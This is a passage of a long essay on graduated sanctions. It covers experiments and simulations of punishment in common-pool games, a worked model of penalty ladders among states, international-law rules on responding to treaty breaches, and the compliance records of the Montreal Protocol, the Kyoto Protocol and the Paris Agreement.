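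DeCaro and colleagues based the guidance on Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions, which they connect with restorative justice. However, the penalty in the game was always two tokens, even for repeated offenses. Their results are good evidence for letting a group discuss its penalties, but offer little evidence about how large the first penalty should be.

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) provides the most direct laboratory evidence on whether graduation itself sustains cooperation. It compared graduated with strict sanctions in a common-pool resource game. Under graduated sanctions, the punishment depended on how often the player had broken the rules before. Graduated sanctions were more effective than strict ones in the long term. Both versions punished offenders, so the difference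 cannot come simply from having penalties, an explanation that the field comparisons cannot rule out.

The advantage appeared in the long term, which fits Ostrom's explanation. The benefit of a mild first penalty can only come later, after the offender has either reformed or received a heavier one. A group that will soon disband has less reason to expect the same benefit. This was also only one experiment, and its players had little to lose compared with a farmer in a drought. I would be more confident in the result if other laboratories had repeated it with different stakes and error rates.

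Van Klingeren and Buskens also varied whether the researchers imposed the type of sanction or the players chose it. They found only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when players choose them. The experiment is a useful check on the argument from the English manors because the laboratory groups did not differ in their laws or land.

### Paying for the punishment

Someone still has to pay to impose a graduated fine, so second-order free-riding remains a problem. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) examined this problem with 20 groups of five. Players could contribute 50 cents to a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared out. In some groups, players could punish free-riders individually after seeing what each player had done. In others, they could pay 50 cents in advance for a "police"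 that fined every free-rider one euro for each player who had paid for it. Eight groups had both options.

Players in the groups with only the police rarely paid for it at first. The experimenters then changed the rules so that anyone who contributed to the pot but did not pay for punishment received the same fine as a free-rider. In the eight groups with both the police and individual punishment, a majority of players now paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared. The old Dutch commons sometimes used a similar rule. In Raalterwoold in 1704, a sworn member who failed to report an offense owed four times the offender's fine.

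The stability was expensive, because players paid for the police even when there was nobody to punish. In the groups with no other form of punishment, average earnings fell by about a third after the change. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, in *State or nature?*, found a similar sensitivity to fixed costs when players voted on whether to use formal or informal sanctions. Formal schemes that players designed themselves were popular and efficient if adopting them cost nothing up front, but otherwise informal sanctions did better. Traulsen and colleagues used flat fines, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would be more willing to fund a system that starts with mild penalties.

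### Fixed neighbors and changing partners

Researchers can vary the severity of punishment over many more rounds in a computer model than in an experiment with students. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) simulated 2,500 players in groups of four. Each player contributed anywhere from none to all of what they had to a common pot, and players could then punish one another. Strict punishers imposed the full penalty on anyone whose contribution fell below a threshold and almost nothing on anyone above it. Graduated punishers imposed a penalty that shrank smoothly as the contribution rose. Players with low scores were more likely to die and be replaced by the offspring of others.

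Strict punishment produced more cooperation when players sat on a grid and always dealt with the same neighbors, while graduated punishment produced more when they met randomly chosen partners. Without any punishment, average contributions ended at about 6% on the grid and 4% among random partners.

On the grid, a player just below a neighbor's threshold had to contribute more or suffer the full penalty repeatedly, so contributions and thresholds rose together. Among random partners, a strict punisher often took the largest loss to his own payoff to punish someone he would never meet again. A graduated punisher lost less, because he gave up little to punish partners who had contributed almost enough.

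This makes it harder to treat Ostrom's finding as a general law, since a village looks more like the grid. But the model leaves out her reasons for mildness. The players never misjudge a contribution, resent a fine or have a record of past offenses, so "graduated" here means only that punishment depends on the size of the shortfall. Punishers also gain by weakening a neighbor, which may free a place for their own offspring. The simulation shows that strictness can work well among people who meet repeatedly if nobody makes mistakes about who deserves punishment, but not that Ostrom's villagers should have raised their first fines.

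### When missing a target brings a shared disaster

In the games described so far, each free-rider makes things a little worse. Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, modeled a different problem, motivated by climate change, in which a group needs a certain number of contributors. If it falls short, all its members may lose what they have left, with a probability that represents the risk of disaster.

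In an invented example, four players have 100 each, contributing costs 10, and the group needs three contributors to avoid a 15% risk of losing everything. If exactly two others contribute, a player should too, because he keeps 90 by contributing and an average of 85 by refusing. If only one other does, his contribution would be wasted, and if all three others do, he can safely keep his 100 without contributing. Cooperation is difficult partly because players are tempted to leave contributing to others and partly because they must trust that enough others will contribute.

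Some players in the model, the punishers, contribute and also pay a tax for an institution that fines those who do not. The institution exists only if enough players pay the tax. Under graduated punishment, the fine rises with the number of free-riders in the group:

fine ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(−g × [D − (N − n)]))

Here D is the number of free-riders, N the size of the group, n the number of contributors it needs, and g the steepness of the increase. In a group of four that needs three contributors, with g set at 2, a lone free-rider pays half the maximum. If there are two free-riders, each pays 88% of the maximum, and if there are three, each pays 98%.

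This graduation differs from that in Ostrom's villages because the fine depends on the danger to the group, regardless of the offender's own record. A player who refuses to contribute for the first time pays a heavy fine if many others are also refusing, while a habitual free-rider pays a small one if everyone else contributes.

Couto and colleagues compared three policies with the same average fine and tax, so that none had an advantage merely from being harsher. The first fixed both the fine and the tax, the second graduated only the fine, and the third graduated both, so that they rose and fell with the number of free-riders. When the risk of disaster was low, groups reached their target more than three times as often with both graduated as with both fixed.

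Graduating the fine alone produced more contributors but had little effect on the number of people willing to pay for the institution. The large improvement came when the tax also fell in periods with few offenders, because supporting the institution then cost very little. Much of the benefit attributed to graduated punishment in the paper's title therefore depends on graduating the tax as well. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, players had to pay the full price of the police even in groups with no offenders.

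The players in this model mix at random, as they do in the simulation where Shimao and Nakamaru found that graduated punishment worked better. Couto and colleagues remark that the best kind of punishment may depend on the specific dilemma. A population in their model can also learn from disaster. A group that misses its target may lose everything it had in that game, but the players then copy more successful strategies and play again.

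More recently, *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) used the same basic game to examine how such institutions form. In its model, a local institution needs a minimum level of agreement within its group, and the members then vote on whether it will reward or punish. That choice matters for local control, but it differs from the choice between a mild and a severe first penalty.

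On this evidence, a small group protecting a resource has good reason to decide who will monitor it, and who the monitors answer to, before debating the size of the fines. A low first fine is reasonable if the members expect to deal with each other for years and one offense does limited damage. It would also help to agree in advance on what happens after the second and third offenses, because a schedule of penalties that nobody applied failed in two of the three Maharashtra communities. The case for extending this advice beyond small groups is much weaker. Cox and colleagues did not analyze large systems that communities do not run themselves, and they remained uncertain whether the principles apply at other scales.

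## Penalties among states that have no common enforcer

The farmers of Castellón could send a serious cheat to the king's court, but governments have no such court above them. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. Any penalty for breaking a treaty therefore usually has to come from the other parties, who will impose one only if they think it is worth the trouble.

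### What a ladder of penalties deters

Suppose a government cares only about costs and benefits. With a fixed penalty, it makes the same calculation as countries A and B did when they chose between restraining and racing. A ladder of penalties, a series of steps that might run from a warning to exclusion or force, adds a second cost. Detection moves the violator up a step, so its next offense will cost it more. Violating does not pay if

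gain < p × (S + δ × L)

Here p is the chance of detection and S is the penalty at the current step. L is what the violator stands to lose later because it is now one step higher. The discount factor δ converts that later loss into its present value. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 10 in the next period counts as 9 now.

A hypothetical agreement punishes detected offenses in three steps. The first offense brings a warning with no penalty, the second a fine of 5, and the third permanent exclusion starting in the next period. Membership is worth 6 per period, and a member gains 4 from each violation. The other members detect half of all violations, and detected offenses stay on a member's record permanently.

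At the last step, a member with two detected offenses risks losing 6 in every later period, or 60 with discounting. The expected loss from one more violation is 0.5 × 0.9 × 60 = 27, far more than the gain of 4, so the member complies. A member with one detected offense risks the fine and the loss of its remaining chances to gain from violations. Those chances are worth only about 2.7, because the average violation at that step costs 2.5 in fines and the next detection ends them.

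| Detected offenses so far | Next penalty | Later loss from moving up a step | Expected cost of a violation that gains 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Warning | 6.8 | 3.0 | Cheats |
| One | Fine of 5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | Cheats |
| Two | Exclusion | 60 | 27 | Complies |

A purely calculating member therefore cheats until the others have caught it twice. Each detection takes two violations on average, so it commits about four in all. More generally:

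average number of violations = steps too weak to deter ÷ chance of detection

If the others detected only one violation in ten, the same ladder would permit about 20 before the member stopped.

A fine of more than 8 would stop this member after its first detection and cut the average number of violations to two. A warning without a penalty will always invite some cheating from such a member, because all it loses by getting caught is the chance to keep cheating without penalty. Exclusion for a first offense would deter it from the start. But in this example, no penalty on the ladder, even if imposed for a first offense, deters a violation that gains more than 27.

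The calculation leaves out what Ostrom's farmers cared about besides money, such as their reputation and whether their neighbors were also obeying. This ladder permits four violations by a member with no such concerns, but a government that has them might stop at the warning.

### What false accusations cost

Monitoring can also produce false accusations. Suppose each honest member has a 2% chance of being wrongly accused each year. A one-strike rule would expel about 18% of honest members within ten years (1 − 0.98^10), a two-strike rule 1.6%, and a three-strike rule less than 0.1%. An agreement with 50 honest members would lose about nine of them under the one-strike rule and most likely none under the three-strike rule. But if each violation has a one-in-two chance of being detected, each extra strike lets a calculating cheat commit two more violations on average before being expelled.

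Repeated accusations are also stronger evidence than a single one. If one member in 20 cheats every year and the rest are honest, the chance that an accused member is cheating is about 57% after one accusation and 97% after accusations in two successive years. A group facing these odds would have good reason to investigate after the first accusation and impose a real penalty after the second.

False accusations even make the ladder deter a little better. In the earlier example, a member that had used up its warning lost little by also using up its fine, since it could comply from then on. If it might be falsely accused later, each unused step protects it from a harsher penalty. With errors of 2% per period, that protection is valuable enough that the fine of 5 now deters, so the calculating member stops after its first detection and commits two violations on average instead of four.

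All this assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. But a government that misreads an unclear rule this year will probably misread it next year too, and one that lacks the staff to count its emissions will still lack them. Repeated offenses of this kind are weak evidence of bad faith, and if penalties escalate with each one, an honest but incapable member will be pushed toward exclusion. How serious this problem is depends on why states break treaties.

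### Managing breaches or punishing them

Scholars of international law have argued about this since the early 1990s. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments rarely set out to break their treaties. Chayes and Chayes adopt this general tendency to comply as a working assumption because they doubt that anyone could measure it. For example, they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible for three reasons. Governments help to write the treaties they sign, so the terms usually suit them. Officials follow established rules because they don't have time to recalculate the advantages and disadvantages of each one. Officials also regard treaties as binding law.

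Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to three other causes. Treaty language is often unclear, sometimes because negotiators could agree only on words that each side could read its own way. Governments may lack the money or expertise to comply, particularly if a treaty requires them to control the behavior of private firms. Even rich states struggle with this. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons program had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite export controls in both countries. And large social or economic changes take years, so a country in breach today may be on its way to complying.

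Chayes and Chayes see penalties as usually the wrong tool, and describe military and economic sanctions as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". They think a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance overall, and they note that many treaties begin with light obligations and tighten them as the parties gain experience. This is also a kind of graduation, applied to obligations instead of penalties.

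Their article also gives an example that supports responding to small violations. The Soviet Union built some radars about 400 kilometers inside its border, although a treaty required such radars to be on the edge of its territory. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to build a later one about 700 kilometers inside. If they were right, a prompt protest, the easiest step in any system of graduated sanctions, might have had some value.

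Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, called this way of thinking the "managerial" school. They describe its remedies as better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They agree that compliance is generally high and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but they think the main reason is that governments sign treaties that require little of them.

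They compare the managerial scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the local orchestras, whose rehearsals have fallen by 75%. She attends concerts in her district and in one without cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She does not consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate its importance with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty lowers both tariffs equally, and if one country cheats, both return to high tariffs for a set time. At an interest rate of 5%, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating. Even permanent punishment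 cannot sustain cuts deeper than about 37%. Deeper cuts require longer punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

A deeper agreement raises the gain from each violation. A fine that deters cheating on a shallow treaty therefore becomes one of the ladder's weak steps in a deep one, and the average number of violations rises. Downs and colleagues add that a penalty only has to outweigh the violator's gain to deter cheating, whether or not it matches the harm to the victim.

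Their best evidence comes from trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members approved retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995 with more demanding rules, approved rulings and retaliation unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the more demanding rules without this protection against cheating. But the WTO's enforcement still depended on the consent of its most powerful member. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which from December 2019 had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing it.

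They also say that governments keep penalties low partly because leaders expect a recession or a powerful industry to tempt them some day to break the rules themselves. Leaders therefore choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to accept when the need arises. Thomas Glick explained the small fines in Castellón in much the same way. A mild penalty in a treaty is therefore weak evidence that its drafters expected honest mistakes, since they may have wanted to be able to break the treaty without severe punishment.

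Neither article establishes how common deliberate cheating is. Downs and colleagues offer their cases as counterexamples to sweeping managerial claims and do not say that they are typical. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for compliance than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They write that their argument "fizzles" if most important treaties involve little temptation to cheat, but they think that unlikely. The trade cases support their view, since few governments could claim to have misunderstood the rules against the farm subsidies they were paying.

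Both articles cite Ostrom's book, but her villages do not fully support either side. Chayes and Chayes use the book to show that small communities can secure compliance without a sovereign, and Downs and colleagues use it as a reference on decentralized enforcement. Her farmers' quasi-voluntary compliance fits the managerial school's view, but it still depended on guards and fines. Graduated sanctions for states could combine the two approaches by starting with questions and offers of help. A government that had lacked staff or misread the rule could then correct its behavior, and one that refused would lose its best excuse before the first penalty.

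### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed studies of treaties' effects in "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they found 224 studies and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception to the finding in the title. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

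*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports on their team's comparison of four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, which they define to include financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results. The most striking failure they describe is the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with worse human rights practices and more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they would face few consequences for ignoring it.

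These results favor Downs and colleagues, particularly because transparency, one of the main managerial remedies, showed no association with success. But treaties with enforcement differ in other ways from those without it. Governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already intend to comply, in which case their compliance would be wrongly attributed to the penalties. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argued in an earlier debate about this selection problem that a treaty can both attract states that are likely to comply and constrain them afterward. Selection would then explain part of a treaty's apparent effect, but evidence of selection would not show that the treaty had no effect.

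The team combined studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error. A tiny effect in a very large sample can therefore score as high as a big effect in a small one. The scores are better evidence that enforcement is associated with some effect than of how large that effect is.

Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless advise that future treaties outside trade and finance "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement. This advice is stronger than an association can support, especially since they also found larger effects around the signing of a treaty than at its later legal stages, when formal penalties could first apply. Their explanation is that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave.

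The review also did not compare mild first penalties with heavy ones. A treaty that began with warnings and one that expelled members immediately could both count as having enforcement. The review's findings give negotiators a reason to include some kind of penalty, but do not show which steps to choose.

### Who would carry out the penalty

Penalties usually harm the states that impose them too. A country that stops buying a violator's oil pays more for oil elsewhere, and one that publicly accuses a neighbor may lose that neighbor's help on other matters. Governments are therefore as prone as villagers to second-order free-riding, which means leaving others to do the punishing.

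In a simple example, one of ten members breaks an agreement and will return to compliance if the other nine each give up trade worth 2. Its compliance is worth 5 to each of them, so together they would give up 18 and gain 45. But if eight countries are enough to force it back, each of the nine would prefer to keep trading while the others impose the penalty, since it would then gain 5 and give up nothing. If two or more of them act on this preference, the penalty fails. If the penalty works only when all nine take part, no country can gain by leaving it to the others, but a single country that refuses for other reasons can make it fail.

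Large states may punish violations alone, because they have enough at stake to bear the full burden themselves. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT, with or without the organization's approval. Downs and colleagues think this helped bring about the stronger rules of the WTO. Chayes and Chayes, whom they quote, are more suspicious of penalties that only major powers can impose and that work mainly against weak countries. Graduated sanctions that only powerful states could use against weaker ones would satisfy few smaller members and would leave open who should punish a great power.

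In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett considered which threats a violator would believe. A government will discount a penalty if it expects the punishers to be worse off for carrying it out. A grim trigger is therefore hard to believe, because after a breach the innocent members would be tempted to forgive it and start again. The problem gets worse as membership grows, because the punishment hurts more innocent countries. Barrett concluded that governments often have to choose between a deep agreement among a few countries and a shallow one among many.

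This gives states a strategic reason to start with mild penalties. They are more likely to carry out a small penalty than a ruinous one, so the violator is more likely to believe the threat. But a small penalty deters only violations that bring small gains. Harsher penalties have to deter the rest, and violators may doubt that states will impose them. If everyone expects the punishing states to give up before exclusion, the fine in the earlier example is effectively the maximum penalty, and the calculating member will never stop cheating.

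Barrett's argument favors penalties that do little harm to the punishers or even benefit them. Governments have only rough equivalents of the sake that Japanese detectives collected from rule-breakers, such as keeping a violator's deposit or withholding a benefit that they would otherwise have to pay for. Tariffs fit this argument less well because they raise prices for consumers in the punishing country, but they also protect that country's producers, which makes the threat politically easier to carry out.

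The penalty also has to fall on the right country. Ronald Mitchell argues, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, that breaking the same rule in return often doesn't do this. It has the same drawback as tit-for-tat among herders, and it may not hurt the offender enough to change its behavior. A ban on the offender's goods or ships is easier to target.

Ostrom thought her findings were relevant to relations between states. She and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane edited *Local Commons and Global Interdependence* (1995), which compared that field with the study of local commons because villagers and governments often have to keep agreements without a ruler to enforce them. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* (McGinnis and Ostrom 1996) gave three reasons for making the connection. First, many local and global problems concern similar things. Second, common-pool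 resource problems have the same underlying structure at both scales, so McGinnis and Ostrom expected similar principles to support cooperation. Third, a global arrangement that undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last.

The second reason is the one that matters for penalties, and it is only partly convincing. Two problems can have the same structure even when the players differ greatly in number, power and knowledge of each other. In Ostrom's account, a guard could be lenient because he knew why a farmer had taken the water. Governments often conceal their reasons, and the officials who answer for a breach may have had no part in it. A village is also usually stronger than any one of its members, while a coalition of states may be weaker than the country it wants to punish.

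Ostrom's later work was cautious. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes large resources that depend on international cooperation as among the most difficult challenges. Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, extended the comparison to the risks of emerging technologies. He judged that the principles apply reasonably well beyond local resources but need some modification for global ones.

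### What international law allows

Even governments that are willing to punish a violator are legally limited in how they can do it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980, lets parties suspend or end a treaty in response to a "material breach". A party commits a material breach by repudiating the treaty without justification or by violating a provision essential to its purpose, so a late report would rarely qualify.

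If only two states have signed, the victim may suspend or terminate the treaty in whole or in part. With more parties the rules are stricter:

- All the other parties together, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers often give disarmament treaties as the example, because one country's secret weapons can make it dangerous for any of the others to stay disarmed.

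A party that wants to use these rights must normally notify the others and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency, though the treaty itself can set different rules. The remedy is also awkward for treaties meant to restrain every party. Suspending a limit on weapons punishes the violator only by releasing the innocent parties from the limit, which starts the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

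Countermeasures are more flexible. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state takes to make another state return to its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. The injured state must first ask the violator to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and account for the gravity of the breach, and should be reversible where possible. The response may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must stop once the other state has met its obligations.

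A countermeasure does not have to copy the offense, but it must be of roughly the same weight. An arbitration tribunal applied this principle in 1978, after France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The United States responded with a plan to suspend some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal did not find the plan clearly disproportionate, although the Air France flights were not an exact match for the Pan Am service.

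The commission left open whether states that the breach has not injured may take countermeasures on behalf of others. This matters for an agreement whose violation harms every state a little without singling any out. These states can always respond with unfriendly acts that break no rule, which lawyers call retorsion. For example, a country with no duty to sell a product or give aid may stop doing so without proving a breach or keeping its response in proportion.

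These general rules permit a stronger response to a more serious breach, but they do much less to support stronger responses to repeated breaches. A government that stops cheating whenever others catch it, and later starts again, can make each countermeasure end before the next offense. Its record may make a new breach look more serious, but no rule requires a stronger response to the third offense than to the first.

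Proportionality can also conflict with deterrence. In the earlier example, a calculating member that had used up its warning would stop cheating only if the fine exceeded 8. If its violation did 3 units of harm to another state, a fine that large might be unlawful as a countermeasure. The WTO has the same difficulty, because its rules limit retaliation to the amount of trade the victim has lost. Governments that want penalties to rise with repetition, or to make up for a low chance of detection, therefore have to write them into the treaty and get the future violator to agree to them.

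## The enforcement record of environmental treaties

Several environmental treaties contain graduated penalties, and a few have used them for more than thirty years. *New Generation of Environmental Noncompliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* classifies the noncompliance procedures of the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol and the wildlife trade convention CITES as classical, and that of the Paris Agreement as a newer type. The four treaties differ in who notices a breach, how mild the first response is, whether violators have reason to fear later responses, and how easily a violator can leave.

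### Ozone: help, cautions and a trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Governments report every year how much they have produced, imported and exported, and most non-compliance cases start from these figures. A party can also accuse another. Under *Annex II* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 1998), it must send the treaty's secretariat a written complaint with supporting evidence, which the secretariat must pass on to the accused within two weeks. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then looks for a solution and makes recommendations to the full membership.

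A government can also report its own noncompliance. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, Israel reported in 2025 that it had consumed 4.33 tons of hydrochlorofluorocarbons the year before, against a limit of 1.6 tons, with both figures weighted by damage to ozone. The committee noted Israel's explanation and its work on a plan to return to compliance.

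UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures* sets out three escalating steps. Step A is help with data, technology, training and money. Step B is a caution. Step C suspends some of the party's rights and privileges under the treaty. In practice the parties usually combine the first two and mention the third. In a typical decision, they treat the country as a member in good standing as long as it follows an agreed timetable, and warn that if it falls behind, the others may stop supplying it with the chemical in question.

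The first hard case came in 1995, when Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland announced that they might not meet the January 1996 deadline for rich countries to stop producing and consuming CFCs. Russia was the serious problem, because it still had large CFC factories and its economy had collapsed. The parties offered to support international funding for the phase-out if Russia supplied proper data and a plan. They also restricted its CFC exports largely to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the restriction, but it needed the money. Donor countries later paid to close the factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, nearly five years late. The parties handled most of the other former Soviet states similarly over the following years.

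The export restriction on Russia is the closest the parties have come to using step C. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the money, which arrived at the same time. But the case fits the reasoning behind mild first penalties. Russia had admitted the problem before the deadline and was short of money, so expelling it would have left the factories running outside the treaty.

Leaving would not have helped Russia much either. The protocol has banned members from importing CFCs from non-members since 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them since 1993. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett gives this ban much of the credit for the treaty's membership, which eventually included every country. The threat was credible because members would lose little by carrying it out, and their own chemical companies were glad to take over the customers of a producer that stayed out.

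### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

All countries were supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which was used mainly to make foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25%. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain the increase, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

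The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign organization, then reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has located all of the rest, partly because much of the world is too far from any suitable station.

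China inspected factories, prosecuted some offenders and promised more monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly the average for 2008–2012, and eastern China probably accounted for more than half of the drop.

The treaty's own reports completely missed the illegal production. Scientists who were monitoring the atmosphere, partly for other reasons, found it about five years after it began. Emissions fell fast once the problem became public, and people often cite the case as a success for the treaty. The parties asked for more research and information but did not formally find China in breach, so the case never reached even a caution. The Chinese government had also promised to stop this production and had its own reasons to shut down the illegal factories. A government that had secretly ordered the production might have responded differently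 to the same evidence.

### Kyoto: a penalty that Canada could walk away from

The Kyoto Protocol gave most industrialized countries a limit on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. A country received allowances equal to its limit and could buy more from countries that had some to spare. Independent experts reviewed the national reports and could refer problems to a compliance committee with two branches. The facilitative branch offered advice and help. The enforcement branch imposed consequences, which UNFCCC (2005), the UN climate convention's text of the procedure, fixed in advance:

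| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Inadequate emissions accounts or reports | Declaration of non-compliance, and a plan to fix the problem, normally within 12 months |
| Failure to meet the conditions for carbon trading | Suspension from trading until the country meets them |
| Emissions above the limit | 1.3 tons deducted from the next period's allowance for each excess ton, an action plan, and a ban on selling allowances |

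These sanctions mostly increase with the seriousness of the violation. For inadequate accounts and reports, the branch also had to consider the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of the non-compliance, which is about as close as a climate treaty has come to Ostrom's principle. It had no such discretion over excess emissions, so a country that missed its limit by accident would lose the same 1.3 tons for each excess ton as one that had never tried to meet it.

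A contested case could take about 35 weeks from referral to final decision if each side used all the time allowed. The procedure for trading suspensions was faster, at about 14 weeks. A country over its limit had 100 days after the expert review to buy enough allowances to cover the excess. These delays mattered little for gases that build up over decades.

On April 17, 2008, the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch found that Greece's system for measuring its emissions did not meet the rules, and barred it from trading (Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* summarizes the case). Mondaq's *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* (2011) reported that Bulgaria lost access to the market for seven months from June 2010, and that Romania lost it in August 2011. Both had allowances to sell because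 their heavy industry had shrunk after communism, so suspension cost them potential income. The branch therefore had some power over countries that wanted to sell, and Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* goes too far in stating that it had "no power of sanction or coercion".

The Kyoto Protocol had little leverage over a country that exceeded its emissions limit. The excess, plus a 30% surcharge, was deducted from the country's allowance for the next period. Over five years, that surcharge is equivalent to interest of about 5.4% a year (1.3^(1/5) = 1.054), which might be enough to discourage delay if the deduction were certain. But the country still had to negotiate its next allowance, so it could ask for a larger one or refuse to accept any limit. The protocol also required an amendment for any compliance procedure with legally binding consequences, yet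 the parties adopted this one by an ordinary decision.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2010 they were more than 15% above it. On December 15, 2011, the government gave notice that it was leaving the protocol. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that staying would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on allowances from abroad. The protocol let any party leave on a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on December 15, 2012, sixteen days before the end of the first commitment period.

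The timing of Canada's withdrawal shows how weak the penalty was. Environment Canada's *A Climate Change Plan* noted that nobody would determine whether a country had met its limit until after its final report, due in April 2014. By then Canada had been out for 16 months. The reports it filed after leaving omitted the additional information that Kyoto required. UNFCCC's *Canada’s withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014) examined whether Canada still owed that information for its years as a member and found the answer unclear, because the protocol did not address the consequences of leaving and the Vienna Convention could be read either way.

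Nobody punished Canada. The United States had never joined the Kyoto Protocol, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand took on no emissions limit for the second period, so they had no limit to which a deduction could apply either. The amendment that created the second period (2013 to 2020) came into force on the final day of that period.

The enforcement branch finished its work in September 2025, and with no third commitment period it has nothing left to enforce. Its last case concerned Liechtenstein, which had not handed over enough allowances and made up the shortfall on September 9, the day before the branch met. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025), the branch saw no need to schedule another meeting and recommended that the parties consider the committee's future, including whether to end it.

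### Paris: a committee that writes letters

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own climate target. It must submit a new plan every five years and report regularly on its progress, but it does not break the treaty by missing the target. A committee of experts oversees the mandatory steps and must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee's strongest measure is to state publicly that a government has failed to submit a required plan or report.

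Only 13 of 195 parties had published a plan in the latest round by the deadline of February 10, 2025, according to *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (Dunne, 2025). The committee wrote to the others, reminded them and offered to talk. Four accepted in the autumn and explained what was delaying them. *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (UN Climate Change, 2025) describes these talks as the committee's first direct consultations. The number of plans rose to 65 by the end of that meeting, 139 by late March 2026 and 149 by July.

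Twelve of the remaining governments had not answered any of the committee's messages about their missing plans or reports. The committee invited them to a consultation in September. It did not have the money to hold its consultations in person. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that the committee's members disagreed, as they had in March, over whether to name the twelve, and again put off the decision. The committee therefore spent at least four months considering whether to name them.

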